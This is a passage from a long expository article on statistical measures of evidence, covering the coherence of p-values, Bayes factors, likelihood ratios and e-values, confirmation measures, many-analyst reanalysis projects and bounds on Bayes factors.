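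Some statisticians reply that one-sided and two-sided tests are too different to compare. Schervish's main example avoids this objection because both hypotheses are intervals. A single measurement from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 comes out at 2.18. For an interval, the p-value from the uniformly most powerful unbiased test adds two tail probabilities, one for each end:

- mean between −0.5 and 0.5: P(Z > 1.68) + P(Z > 2.68) = 0.0465 + 0.0037 = 0.0502
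- mean between −0.82 and 0.52: P(Z > 1.66) + P(Z > 3.00) = 0.0485 + 0.0013 = 0.0498

The second interval contains the first, yet its p-value is lower. The second interval's upper end is slightly closer to the measurement, which adds 0.0020 to the p-value, but its lower end is much farther away, which subtracts 0.0024. An analyst working at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the mean is in the wide interval but not the hypothesis that it is in the narrow one.

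The p-values 0.0502 and 0.0498 are almost the same, but the gap can be much larger. *A classical measure of evidence for general null hypotheses* (Patriota, 2012) gives an example with 100 observations of two quantities, which have standard deviations of 1 and averages of 0.14 and −0.16. The p-value is 0.10 for "both means are zero" and 0.03 for "the two means are equal". The data are almost equally far from both hypotheses (the test statistics are 4.52 and 4.50), but the first test uses a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom and the second uses one with one degree of freedom, under which a value of 4.5 is rarer. The same thing happens in a regression with two predictors and ten data points, where the p-values for each coefficient being zero are 0.03 and 0.045, and the p-value for both being zero is 0.10.

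A simple repair is to use the divergence p-value, the highest two-sided p-value among the single values in the hypothesis. Schervish's intervals then get 0.093 and 0.097, in the right order. Schervish doubts that this is very useful, because every interval that contains the measurement gets a p-value of 1. Someone who only wants to know whether the data are compatible with a hypothesis may find that reasonable. But the repair reduces power. In the transplant study, "θ = 1/2" and "θ is at most 1/2" would both get 0.070, so physicians who had predicted harm could no longer report 0.035.

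Schervish also considers whether the wide interval gets a lower p-value because it includes means that fit badly. This explanation fails in general. Suppose a measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown θ, and the result is 1. The p-value is 0.5 for "θ is between 2 and 3" and also 0.5 for "θ is between 2 and 100", although values near 100 fit very badly.

### Bayes factors and the difference between change and level

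Lavine and Schervish showed in *Bayes Factors* (1999) that Bayes factors have the same flaw. A constructed example illustrates this with three simple hypotheses, A, B and C, exactly one of which is true. Their prior probabilities are 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, and the data are ten times as probable under A as under B or C.

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Posterior probability | Bayes factor against the rest | Maximised ratio against the rest |
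|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.092 | 10 | 10 |
| A or B | 0.99 | 0.991 | 1.09 | 10 |

The factor of 1.09 for "A or B" is a weighted average, (0.01 × 10 + 0.98 × 1)/0.99. It is close to 1 because B has most of the weight and fits the data no better than C. So the data support A by a factor of 10 but "A or B" by only 1.09, even though "A or B" must be true if A is.

The posterior probabilities in the table are in the right order because "A or B" is always at least as probable as A. This suggests replying to Schervish that coherence is a sensible requirement for the support a hypothesis has after the data are in, but that a Bayes factor measures how much the data changed that support. A broad hypothesis need not gain as much support as a narrow one.

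The transplant data show both at once. Take a prior with half its weight on θ = 1/2 and the other half spread uniformly from 0 to 1:

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Posterior probability | Bayes factor against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 3.6 |
| θ is at most 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 9.8 |

The broader hypothesis is still slightly more probable than the narrower one, so the probabilities are coherent. But its probability fell much further, because it included values below 1/2, which a result of seven out of eight makes very implausible. A measure of change in probability has to reflect this larger fall.

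Peter Bacchetti pushed this reply further in a 2012 discussion on CTSpedia, a website for clinical researchers. In his example, A and B each have a prior probability of 1/4 and C has 1/2, and the data rule out B but fit A and C equally well. We can think of A, B and C as suspects and the data as an alibi for B. The alibi raises the probability that A did it from 1/4 to 1/3, but lowers the probability that A or B did it from 1/2 to 1/3. Any measure that is positive when the data make a hypothesis more probable and negative when they make it less probable must therefore count the alibi in favour of "A" and against "A or B". Bacchetti concludes that no sensible measure of support can be coherent in Schervish's sense.

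That is too strong as it stands, because posterior odds are coherent and some people call them a measure of support. But posterior odds include the prior odds, so two physicians who agree about the transplant data but not about how plausible the null was beforehand would report different "evidence". Royall distinguished evidence from belief to prevent this confusion. If evidence means how much the data change the odds, Bacchetti's example shows that coherence can't be a requirement on evidence.

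### What coherence rules out

The maximised likelihood ratio is coherent. As Bickel puts it, this measure cannot support a hypothesis over any hypothesis that the first one entails, because adding values to a hypothesis can never lower its highest likelihood. *A measure of evidence based on the likelihood-ratio statistics* describes the resulting scale as a possibility measure, which obeys different rules from probability. For the transplant data, "θ is above 1/2" scores 1 and "θ is at most 1/2" scores 0.08, so the two don't add up to 1. A score of 1 means only that nothing in the data counts against the hypothesis. But the maximised ratio is coherent in the suspects example because the alibi doesn't change it. With or without the alibi, it is 1 for "A" against the other suspects and 1 for "A or B" against C.

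Some e-values are coherent and others are not. Suppose the instrument that may be biased by one unit gives a reading half a unit too high, and the alternative is "no bias". The log-optimal e-value, or numeraire, is 1.00 against "the instrument reads one unit high", because the reading fits that hypothesis and the alternative equally well. Against "the instrument is off by one unit in either direction", it is 1.46. The numeraire therefore gives some evidence against the broader hypothesis but none against a narrower one that implies it. Universal inference gives 1.00 against both, and it is always coherent because enlarging the null never lowers the maximum likelihood it divides by.

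David Bickel raised the issue of coherence in *Coherent testing and safe testing* (2024), a contribution to the Royal Statistical Society's discussion of *Safe Testing*. The numeraire e-value is never smaller than the universal inference e-value and can be larger, so Larsson and colleagues call universal inference inadmissible. Requiring coherence here means giving up the larger e-value. It isn't obvious that this is a mistake, but two reasonable requirements, coherence and admissibility, lead to different e-values.

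Even if everyone accepted coherence, most of the freedom to choose a measure would remain. Any way of scoring single parameter values becomes coherent if each composite hypothesis gets the score of its best-supported value. For the laboratory's 100 measurements, the scores could come from the average, the sign count or the sum of squares, so coherence would not rule out any of the p-values of 0.046, 0.27 and 0.37 for a mean of zero. For the transplant data, universal inference gives 3.6, 7.0 or 10.7 depending on the bet, and each bet gives the same number against "θ = 1/2" and "θ is at most 1/2". The results are coherent as long as the bettor uses the same bet for both. Someone who backs the uniform prior from 0 to 1 against the narrow null and the uniform prior from 1/2 to 1 against the broad one gets 3.6 and 7.0, which is incoherent.

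Patriota set minimum requirements for a coherent measure: the impossible hypothesis scores 0, the hypothesis that covers everything scores 1, and a broader hypothesis never scores less than a narrower one. A referee pointed out that many measures meet these requirements, including posterior probabilities. Patriota then also required that the measure use no prior and stay the same when the parameters are rescaled. His proposal compares the two distances in his example with the same distribution, which gives 0.104 for "both zero" and 0.105 for "equal". These values are coherent, but the value for "equal" has risen from 0.03, so the evidence against equality is weaker than before.

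### Twenty-one requirements

Chugg and colleagues collected 21 requirements from the error-probability, Bayesian and likelihood traditions, with a few of their own, and checked the four kinds of measure against them. They treat subjective priors (the analyst's own) separately from objective ones (set by a formal rule). They also distinguish what holds for every e-value from what holds for at least one. These are some of the requirements on which the measures differ:

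| Requirement | p-value | Maximised ratio | Bayes factor, subjective prior | Bayes factor, objective prior | Every e-value | Some e-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't depend on the analyst | partly | yes | no | yes | partly | yes |
| Coherence | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Consistency | no | partly | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Needs no rival hypothesis | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
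| Bounds long-run error rates | yes | partly | no | no | yes | yes |
| Strict likelihood principle | no | yes | yes | no | no | partly |
| Same result in batches as all at once | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Combines sources whose dependence is unknown | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Consistency means, roughly, that the measure comes to favour the true hypothesis as the data accumulate. Grendár (2011), in *Is the p-value a good measure of evidence?*, proposed a version of it as a criterion alongside coherence. This version requires that, among the data sets that give strong evidence against a hypothesis, the share in which the hypothesis is true should shrink to zero as samples grow. P-values fail because a true null produces p < 0.01 one time in a hundred at any sample size. If 90% of the nulls that researchers test are true, about 8% of the results below 0.01 come from true nulls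 even in enormous samples. If 99.9% are true, the share is 91%. A fixed threshold on the likelihood ratio between two simple hypotheses meets the criterion. The maximised ratio fails it when the null is a single point, because the ratio still exceeds 32 in about 0.8% of large samples from a true null.

Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the measure. A p-value threshold of 0.01 is meant to keep the error rate at 1% for every sample size. Greenland's *Valid P-Values Behave Exactly as They Should* (2019) discusses several such properties that critics have presented as fatal flaws, including sensitivity to sample size and dependence on the investigators' sampling intentions.

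Some requirements conflict directly. Bayesians reject the requirement that evidence not depend on the analyst, and likelihoodists reject the requirement that a measure give evidence against a hypothesis without comparing it to another. Bayesian Spectacles' *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II* uses "coherence" in another sense, to mean that the result is the same whether the data arrive in batches or all at once. The post argues that Bayes factors have this property because they are sensitive to the prior, and that methods designed to be robust to the prior lose it.

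The laboratory data illustrate this. If the first 25 measurements also average 0.2, their Bayes factor with τ = 1 is 0.32. The Bayes factor for the other 75, with the prior updated on the first 25, is 2.3. The product is 0.72, the same as for all 100 at once. The fractional Bayes factor does not require a choice of τ. With the smallest usable fraction each time, it is 0.32 for the first 25 and 0.51 for the other 75, a product of 0.16, but 0.72 for all 100 together. An analyst who wants to avoid the prior must accept a total that depends on how the data were divided.

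Chugg and colleagues say that their list "is not a scorecard", because the entries don't carry equal weight even within the traditions that endorse them. The number of ticks a measure gets also depends on how the requirements are divided into entries. The likelihood principle appears twice, in a strict and a loose form, and so does the requirement that evidence should accumulate over studies.

Even so, they write that e-values, judged only by properties that all e-values share, satisfy more requirements than any other measure that can handle composite hypotheses. But in their table, subjective Bayes factors get 14 full ticks and e-values get 12. The claim holds if Bayes factors get no credit in the six rows about combining studies and stopping early, where their ticks come without a general guarantee on error rates, a deduction that a frequentist would make but a Bayesian would not.

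The "some e-value" column has still more full ticks, 19, but it does not describe a single measure, because different e-values earn different ticks. Universal inference is coherent, but recent work suggests that it may not be consistent. The e-value that always equals 1 also meets many of the requirements. It is coherent, does not depend on the analyst, the units or the stopping rule, never gives misleading evidence against a true null, and gives the same total whether the data are analysed in batches or all at once. It is ruled out because it is not consistent. A useful list of requirements must include some demand that the measure respond to the data. Power and log-optimality are demands of this kind, but there is disagreement about them.

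According to the table, all three traditions endorse only three of the 21 requirements: evidence should be a single number, come in degrees, and accumulate over a fixed set of independent studies. Every measure meets the first two, but the maximised ratio fails the third. If one hospital sees seven of eight children become over-reactive and another sees one of eight, each has a ratio of 12.6 against θ = 1/2, and the product is 158. The pooled data are eight of 16, which gives a ratio of 1. So the three shared requirements exclude only the maximised ratio, which does best on coherence.

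### The same problem in confirmation theory

Philosophers who study how evidence confirms hypotheses have a version of this dispute that doesn't involve composite hypotheses or choices of prior. Even when everyone agrees on the probability of each hypothesis before and after the data, they can disagree about which evidence is stronger. For example, one test result might raise the probability that a patient has a common disease from 0.5 to 0.9, while another raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.01 to 0.1.

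| Measure of confirmation | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Ratio | 1.8 | 10 |
| Odds ratio | 9 | 11 |

The common disease gets more support by the difference measure but less by the ratio and by the odds ratio, which here is the Bayes factor. The three measures disagree about how much the data helped or hurt the hypothesis, but they always agree on whether the data helped or hurt it, since each is at its neutral value exactly when the probability stays the same.

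Branden Fitelson showed in 1999 that many arguments about confirmation depend on the choice of measure, often without acknowledgment, and called this the problem of measure sensitivity. A standard example adds an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis. Suppose the probability of flu is 0.2, flu always causes fever, and the overall probability of fever is 0.5. A fever then raises the probability of flu from 0.2 to 0.4, and the probability of "the patient has flu and a coin will land heads tomorrow" from 0.1 to 0.2. Most people feel that the fever confirms the second hypothesis less than the first. The difference between the new and old probabilities is smaller for the second hypothesis (0.1 against 0.2), and so is the odds ratio (2.25 against 2.67), but the ratio of the new probability to the old is 2 for both. Explaining the intuition by saying that irrelevant additions dilute confirmation therefore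 already presupposes that the ratio is the wrong measure.

### Deriving a measure from axioms

The statistician I. J. Good argued for the Bayes factor, or its logarithm, from two conditions. The weight of evidence should depend only on how probable the data are if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and this weight and the prior probability should together determine the posterior probability. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities, which is the Bayes factor, so the weight has to determine the Bayes factor. If the weight is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the weights of independent pieces of evidence can be added.

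The conclusion depends almost entirely on the first condition. A test result with a Bayes factor of 9 raises one patient's probability of disease from 0.5 to 0.9 and another's from 0.01 to 0.083. The difference measure is 0.40 for the first patient and 0.07 for the second. This measure depends on the prior probability, so Good's condition rules it out. That looks right to anyone who thinks the test result is the same evidence in both cases. A defender of the difference measure would reject the condition, because the first patient's diagnosis became much more secure and the second's didn't, and on this view that is what confirmation means.

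Other plausible conditions favour other measures. For example, it seems natural that data should support two hypotheses equally if both give the data the same probability. "Flu" and "flu and heads" both give fever a probability of 1, so this condition favours the ratio, which is 2 for both, over the odds ratio. The philosopher Peter Milne defended the logarithm of the ratio in 1996 as the "one true measure" of confirmation. Someone who trusts the intuition about irrelevant additions can instead reject the condition, because the two conflict.

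The same is true of the statistical axioms. Zhang's second axiom, that support for a hypothesis carries over to any broader one, implies that every card drawn from a shuffled deck is evidence of a trick deck, even though the axiom sounds like simple logic. It also conflicts with the equally simple idea that data support a hypothesis if they make it more probable, as the alibi shows. Bickel derives the maximised ratio from the law of likelihood and inference to the best explanation, but a reader who would rather average over explanations has no reason to accept the second premise.

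Some formal requirements are less controversial than the measures themselves, and these rule out bad candidates. Hardly anyone would defend a measure that changed when the laboratory switched from grams to ounces, or one that summarized a hypothesis by its lowest likelihood. But the requirements strong enough to single out one measure have so far been about as controversial as that measure. Birnbaum's theorem is the clearest example. Many frequentists thought its two premises were harmless until they saw that the likelihood principle followed, and then they looked for a premise to reject.

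## How often the choice changes the conclusion in real studies

Published comparisons suggest that p-values and Bayes factors usually agree on which hypothesis the data favour, but often disagree on whether the evidence is strong, especially when the p-value is just below 0.05. Conclusions vary more when different research teams also decide for themselves how to prepare and model the data.

### 855 published t tests

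In *Statistical Evidence in Experimental Psychology*, Wetzels, Matzke and colleagues (2011) collected 855 t tests from 252 articles published in two psychology journals in 2007. For each test they computed a two-sided p-value, an effect size and a Bayes factor with the standard Cauchy prior from the Bem dispute. They used the reported t values and sample sizes, so only the measure varied.

They give the example of an earlier experiment in which a researcher led ten of 20 people to move in a portly way and then asked everyone to rate a stranger. The ten's ratings were 0.93 standard deviations closer to the stereotype of overweight people than the others' were, which psychologists call a large effect. The two-sided p-value was 0.051, and the Bayes factor for an effect was only 1.56.

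In virtually all 855 tests, the measures agreed about which hypothesis the data favoured, but not about how strongly. Of the results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, 70% had a Bayes factor below 3, which Jeffreys called worth no more than a bare mention. The default Bayes factor for a t test is also an e-value, so these results had e-values below 3, short of the 20 needed to reject a hypothesis at the 5% level. The maximised likelihood ratio makes the same results look stronger. In large samples it rises from 6.8 at p = 0.05 to 28 at p = 0.01, and Royall called a ratio of 8 fairly strong evidence.

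The 70% depends partly on the prior. With a normal prior centred on zero, the formula from the laboratory example gives a Bayes factor of at most 2.1 at p = 0.05 and 6.5 at p = 0.01, however wide the prior is. The maximum reaches 3 at about p = 0.03, so results with p-values between 0.03 and 0.05 stay in the lowest category for every width. The category for results between 0.01 and 0.03 depends on the width.

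Restricting the prior to the predicted direction makes a bigger difference. At p = 0.05 it raises the maximum Bayes factor from 2.1 to 4.0. In the experiment on portly movement, where the researcher had predicted the direction, it would raise the default Bayes factor from 1.56 to about 3.

The default Bayes factor sometimes favours the null even when the p-value is significant. In a memory experiment, people remembered both positive words (t = 2.24, p = 0.028) and negative words (t = 2.03, p = 0.046) better than neutral ones, with 79 degrees of freedom in each test. *On Bayes factors for hypothesis tests* gives default Bayes factors of 0.98 and 0.64, both slightly in favour of the null. The default prior puts half its weight on effects of at least one standard deviation, but the observed effects were about a quarter of that. With priors concentrated on small effects, the Bayes factors favour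 the alternative, though not strongly.

Disagreements about which hypothesis the data favour seem to be more common in clinical research. *Bayes factor benefits for clinical psychology* reanalysed 2,431 tests from 272 studies of children and adolescents. Among the tests with correctly reported p-values, 55% of the Bayes factors did not strongly support the hypothesis the researchers had claimed, and 22% supported the opposite one. Where researchers had used a test to argue that there was no effect, 23% of the Bayes factors supported that conclusion and 27% supported an effect.

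Some of this conflict comes from misreading p-values, because a p-value above 0.05 does not measure support for the null. The experiment on portly movement narrowly missed significance, yet its Bayes factor favoured an effect. *Why You Should Report Bayes Factors in Your Transcranial Brain Stimulation Studies* warns that in small samples of about ten participants, a p-value as high as 0.45 can accompany an inconclusive Bayes factor.

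### Four teams, two data sets

Wetzels and colleagues applied every measure mechanically, but in *Multiple Perspectives on Inference for Two Simple Statistical Scenarios* (van Dongen, van Doorn and colleagues, 2019), four teams of statisticians analysed the same two data sets with the methods they preferred and wrote short interpretations. They used the first to examine whether an allergy drug, cetirizine, is associated with birth defects, which occurred in 14 of 181 exposed pregnancies and 97 of 1,685 others. They used the second to examine whether activity in the amygdala, a brain region, is associated with perceived stress in 13 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder.

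| Team and method | Cetirizine | Amygdala |
|---|---|---|
| Lakens and Hennig, p-values | 0.37 | 0.047 (linear correlation), 0.062 (rank correlation) |
| Morey and Homer, p-values | 0.29 | 0.047 |
| Gronau, van Doorn and Wagenmakers, Bayes factor, effect in either direction | 1.6 for no effect | 2 for a correlation |
| The same team, effect in the predicted direction only | 1.8 for more defects | 3.9 for a positive correlation |
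| Gelman, estimate and standard error | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.6 ± 0.4 (slope on log scales) |

All four teams found the data inconclusive or likely to be so, although their numbers fall on both sides of conventional boundaries. For the amygdala data, significance at the 5% level depends on the type of correlation used. For cetirizine, the direction of the Bayes factor depends on the prior. Both Bayes factors come from the same team, which fits the psychologist Daniël Lakens's suggestion in the discussion afterwards that there might be more variation within statistical approaches than between them.

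The analysts did not reach different verdicts, because they did not apply cut-offs mechanically. Lakens and the statistician Christian Hennig obtained p = 0.047 but discounted it, since the original researchers had probably tested several correlations. They also rejected a difference in birth defects of ten percentage points or more (p < 0.001), but still called the data inconclusive because the data did not exclude a difference of five points, which would probably be unacceptable.

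van Dongen and colleagues see tentative support for a remark that Jeffreys made to Fisher in 1937, that they would disagree about an inference only "once in a blue moon". The test was an easy one, however. The organisers avoided data sets with an obvious answer, and Hennig and Lakens both wondered what would have happened with clearer data. Richard Morey pointed out that none of the analysts had anything invested in the answers, unlike most researchers who publish an analysis.

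### Many teams, one data set

Larger projects give many analysts the same data and let them make almost every decision. In one, the football project that Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (*Many Analysts, One Data Set*, 2018) gave 29 teams records of 146,028 pairs of players and referees. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio, which is above 1 if darker-skinned players are more likely to get a red card, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect and nine did not. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of covariates. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs and expertise nor peer ratings of their work explained the spread in estimates.

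The sociologist Nate Breznau and colleagues asked teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* reports results from 71 teams. Slightly more than half of their estimates were not significant, a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. The teams drew 89 conclusions. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12.

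Neuroscientists led by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer ran a similar project with brain scans of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles, a data set described in *fMRI data of mixed gambles*. Seventy teams answered yes or no to nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. According to *The Failure of Blobology*, 84% said yes to one hypothesis, between 22% and 37% to five others, and about 6% to the remaining three. In a 2025 project with another imaging method, 38 teams agreed more closely. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* found that at least 80% of them gave the same answer on five of seven hypotheses about the whole group of participants.

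These projects each studied one or two data sets, which the organisers may have picked because they expected disagreement. The 2026 collaboration behind *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies instead. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses:

- 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study
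- 24% found no effect or an inconclusive result
- 2% found an effect in the opposite direction

For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst confirmed the original conclusion. If each reanalysis had the same 74% chance of confirming its claim, all five analysts would have confirmed only about 22 claims, so some claims must depend much more on the choice of analysis than others. Every analyst agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the claims from experiments, but for less than a third of those from observational data. The analysts' effect sizes also tended to be smaller than the published ones, with a median of 0.35 standard deviations against 0.43. This may be partly because all the published claims rested on a significant result, and researchers may have favoured analyses that gave one.

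### What the spread comes from

None of these projects estimated how much of the spread comes from the choice of evidence measure. For the estimates, that share must be close to zero, because odds ratios and effect sizes are not measures of evidence. Switching from p-values to Bayes factors cannot change an odds ratio from 0.89 to 2.93. To compare estimates, the 2026 collaboration also required everyone to report a correlation or a z, t, F or chi-square statistic (or a non-parametric equivalent).

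The conclusions are harder to interpret, because an analyst who reports "no effect" may have found a smaller estimate or demanded stronger evidence. The 2026 collaboration let analysts use any method to reach their conclusions. It lists the choice between frequentist, Bayesian and likelihoodist methods as one of many sources of variation, but does not separate the effect of that choice from the effects of the others.

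Researchers who have looked into why analysts of the same data reach different results have mostly found causes other than the choice of evidence measure. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a 2025 study with several analysts, summarises the earlier explanations. Breznau and colleagues could not trace 95% of the variation in their results to any identifiable decision. In the brain-scan project, the researchers identified the software and the method of correcting for multiple testing as reasons for the mixed results. Of these explanations, the correction is the most like a choice of evidence measure, because it determines how strong the evidence for activity in a region has to be. A later analysis of the football data found more similar results among teams that their peers had more confidence in, which seems to conflict with the original finding that peer ratings did not explain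 the spread.

Such attributions can also be unstable. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) used 15 modelling decisions to explain the variation in the immigration results. With a random 20 of the human teams instead of all of them, its estimate of the variation between teams became unstable and rose to about 81%. Many projects have had only a few dozen teams.

A study could separate the sources of variation by keeping every team's prepared data and model and computing several evidence measures from each. Differences between measures within a team would show the effect of the measure, and differences between teams on the same measure would show the effect of everything else. Wetzels and colleagues made the first comparison, using one fixed analysis per data set.

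AI agents make larger studies practical, whereas *Nonstandard Errors*, a finance project with human analysts, took about 27 person-years of volunteer work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about the same market data, and the middle half of their estimates spanned as much as 10.7 percentage points a year. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) studies the analysis process in controlled experiments that vary the underlying model and the prompt. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) counts an analysis as supporting a claim if p is below 0.10, and it recalculates the share of supportive analyses at other cut-offs for 306 papers. This changes the threshold but not the analyses, and the measure of evidence could be changed in the same way. One weakness of the study is that the agents' training data probably include most of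 the papers.

### Where the measures agree and where they part

When the effect is large and the sample is reasonably large, the choice of measure rarely changes the conclusion. Suppose the transplant study had been five times as large with the same proportions, so that 35 of the 40 children who changed had become over-reactive. The five versions of the p-value would all be below 0.00001. The four priors that gave Bayes factors from 1.6 to 7.0 would give factors from about 1,700 to 81,000, and the bets on θ = 0.6 and θ = 0.8 would pay about 190 and 143,000 dollars. These numbers differ more than the originals did, but each is strong evidence against θ = 1/2 by any usual standard.

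Measures also tend to agree when they respond to similar alternatives. Oliveira and colleagues computed several indices for every possible small table rather than for data from real studies. The p-values from the likelihood ratio and chi-square tests behaved much like a Bayesian index based on uniform priors, while those from Fisher's and Barnard's tests changed in jumps. In the memory experiment, the measures disagreed because the default prior favored effects far larger than the ones the t test had detected.

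The conflict is also smaller for one-sided questions. In the transplant data, the hypothesis "θ is at most 1/2" has a p-value of 0.035, close to its posterior probability of 0.02 under a uniform prior. The hypothesis "θ = 1/2" has a p-value of 0.070, but its posterior probability is 0.22 if its prior probability is 1/2.

The measures disagree most often when the p-value is between 0.01 and 0.05. Such a result is good enough for most journals, but its two-sided Bayes factor is usually below 3. A modest change in the prior or the test statistic, or a switch to a one-sided test, can therefore move the Bayes factor across a conventional threshold.

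With a point null, the gap between p-values and Bayes factors widens as the sample grows, as in the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Wetzels and colleagues therefore doubt that a stricter threshold of 0.01 would help for long, because researchers would collect more data to meet it. The formula for the laboratory example supports this. With τ = 1, a result at exactly p = 0.01 gives a Bayes factor above 3 against the null only if there are fewer than about 80 measurements. With more than about 750, the Bayes factor favours the null.

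## Reporting bounds, ranges and averages instead of one value

An analyst who can defend several values can report the largest value that any reasonable choice would give, show how the value changes with the choice, or average the values. Each approach still involves a choice, though often one that is easier to agree on.

### The largest Bayes factor that any prior can give

Edwards, Lindman and Savage showed in 1963 how to use upper limits on Bayes factors. No prior can raise the Bayes factor for the transplant data above 12.6, but only a prior with all its weight on θ = 7/8 reaches that limit. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, therefore also calculated limits for priors that don't favour particular alternatives.

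If the prior must be symmetric about 1/2, a physician who puts weight on θ = 7/8 must put the same weight on θ = 1/8, where a result of seven out of eight is almost impossible. Half the weight then adds almost nothing, and the upper limit on the Bayes factor falls to 6.3. No symmetric prior gives a larger Bayes factor, because each one is a mixture of such pairs, and an average over pairs can't exceed the value for the best pair.

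The prior that reaches 6.3 still singles out two values of θ. If the prior density also never rises with distance from 1/2, every allowed prior is a mixture of uniform distributions centred on 1/2. The best of these runs from about 0.04 to 0.96 and gives 3.7. The same steps work for the laboratory's 100 measurements:

| Priors allowed | Largest Bayes factor, seven of eight | Largest Bayes factor, 100 measurements |
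|---|---|---|
| Any | 12.6 | 7.4 |
| Symmetric about the null | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Symmetric, never rising away from the null | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Symmetric Beta (left), normal centred on zero (right) | 3.6 | 2.2 |

With these bounds, a reader can call evidence weak without choosing a single prior. A physician who starts at even odds and uses a prior of the type in the third row must still give the null a probability of at least 21%. For a normal mean with p = 0.05, the minimum is 29%, and Berger and Sellke concluded that p-values can be highly misleading about the evidence against a point null.

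A high upper bound is less informative, as Berger and Sellke acknowledge, because a sensible prior may give a Bayes factor far below it. As in the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, a million measurements that average 0.002 have the same upper bounds as the laboratory's 100 measurements, but with τ = 1 their Bayes factor is only 0.007. The transplant data are easier to handle because θ must lie between 0 and 1. Every prior of the type in the third row gives a Bayes factor between 1 and 3.7, so readers who use such priors have a lower bound as well as an upper one.

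Someone still has to decide which priors to allow. Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, want a class that contains every reasonable prior but few unreasonable ones, and they consider the class of all priors too extreme. Symmetry is a natural requirement only when the null is θ = 1/2. For 14 successes in 20 trials against a null rate of 40%, they tried four substitutes:

- the prior's median is 40%, which gives a limit of 20
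- the prior is symmetric and single-peaked after a change of scale, which gives 12
- the prior's median and its only peak are both at 40%, which gives 11
- the prior is a Beta distribution with a mean of 40%, which gives 8.4

They prefer the change of scale, as a compromise between too large a class and too small a one.

### A limit from the p-value alone

Readers of an article often have nothing but a p-value. In 2001 Sellke, Bayarri and Berger published a limit on the Bayes factor against the null that needs nothing else:

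1 / (−e × p × ln p)

Here e is about 2.718, and the formula applies when p is below 1/e, or about 0.37. It comes from treating the p-value as the data. If the null is true and the data are continuous, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so its density is 1. If the null is false, small p-values should be more common. A simple family of densities with this property is κp^(κ−1), where κ lies between 0 and 1 and smaller values of κ put more p-values near zero. The null density is 1, so the Bayes factor is also κp^(κ−1). It is largest when κ = 1/ln(1/p), and substituting that κ gives the formula.

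The limit for the laboratory's p-value of 0.046 is 2.6, as in the third row of the table. Sellke (2017), in *On the Interpretation of P-Values*, calls the rule "rough and ready" and finds that it works well for z-tests.

The formula uses only the p-value, so the limit depends on every choice that affects the p-value. The laboratory's sign test, with p = 0.27, gives a limit of 1.0 instead of 2.6. For the transplant data, the limit is 2.0 with the exact conditional p-value of 0.070 and 3.2 with the asymptotic p-value of 0.034. If the physicians had planned to stop at the first child to improve, the p-value would be 0.008 and the limit 9.7.

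The formula's limits of 2.0 and 3.2 do not hold for the transplant data, where the uniform prior from 0 to 1 gives a Bayes factor of 3.6. The derivation assumes that every p-value from 0 to 1 can occur, but with eight changers only five two-sided exact p-values are possible.

The formula doesn't produce an e-value either, because its average is infinite when the null is true. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, describe it as an overoptimistic upper bound, since it uses whichever κ gives the largest value for the observed p. They obtain an e-value by averaging κp^(κ−1) over all κ from 0 to 1, which gives 1.5 for p = 0.070 and 1.9 for p = 0.046.

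### Curves over the prior

Berger and Sellke preferred to publish the Bayes factor for a wide range of priors, so that readers could look up the value for their own prior. For the laboratory data with normal priors, the Bayes factor against the null is 1 when τ is zero, peaks at 2.2 when τ is 0.17, and falls back to 1 when τ is 0.70. Once τ exceeds 2.2, the data favour the null by more than 3 to 1. Readers who expect a bias of a few tenths of a unit therefore see slight evidence for one, and readers who expect several units see evidence against it. The drawback is that the article no longer has a single number to quote.

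Few researchers have a feel for the width of a prior. In 2023 Valen Johnson and colleagues proposed Bayes factor functions, which plot the Bayes factor against an effect size instead. The analyst uses a prior with two peaks, one on each side of zero, and moves the peaks outward. Johnson's group first used the normal-moment prior, a normal density multiplied by the square of the effect. For the laboratory data it gives these Bayes factors for the alternative:

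| Prior peaks at an effect of | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

*Bayes factor functions for testing partial correlation coefficients* (2025) presents Bayes factor functions as a way to avoid specifying a single parameter value under the alternative. The analyst must still choose the shape of the prior, which can matter as much as where it peaks. *On Bayes factor functions* (Datta, Guha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 observations whose average is one standard error from zero. With inverse-moment priors, which have almost no weight near zero, the evidence for the null reaches 20 to 1 when the peaks are at 0.32 standard deviations, but with Cauchy priors, which are highest at zero, it reaches 20 to 1 only at a scale of 2.6 standard deviations.

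Datta and colleagues note that the two curves are hard to compare because one uses the position of the peaks and the other uses the scale. They suggest matching priors by their interquartile range.

### Sets of priors

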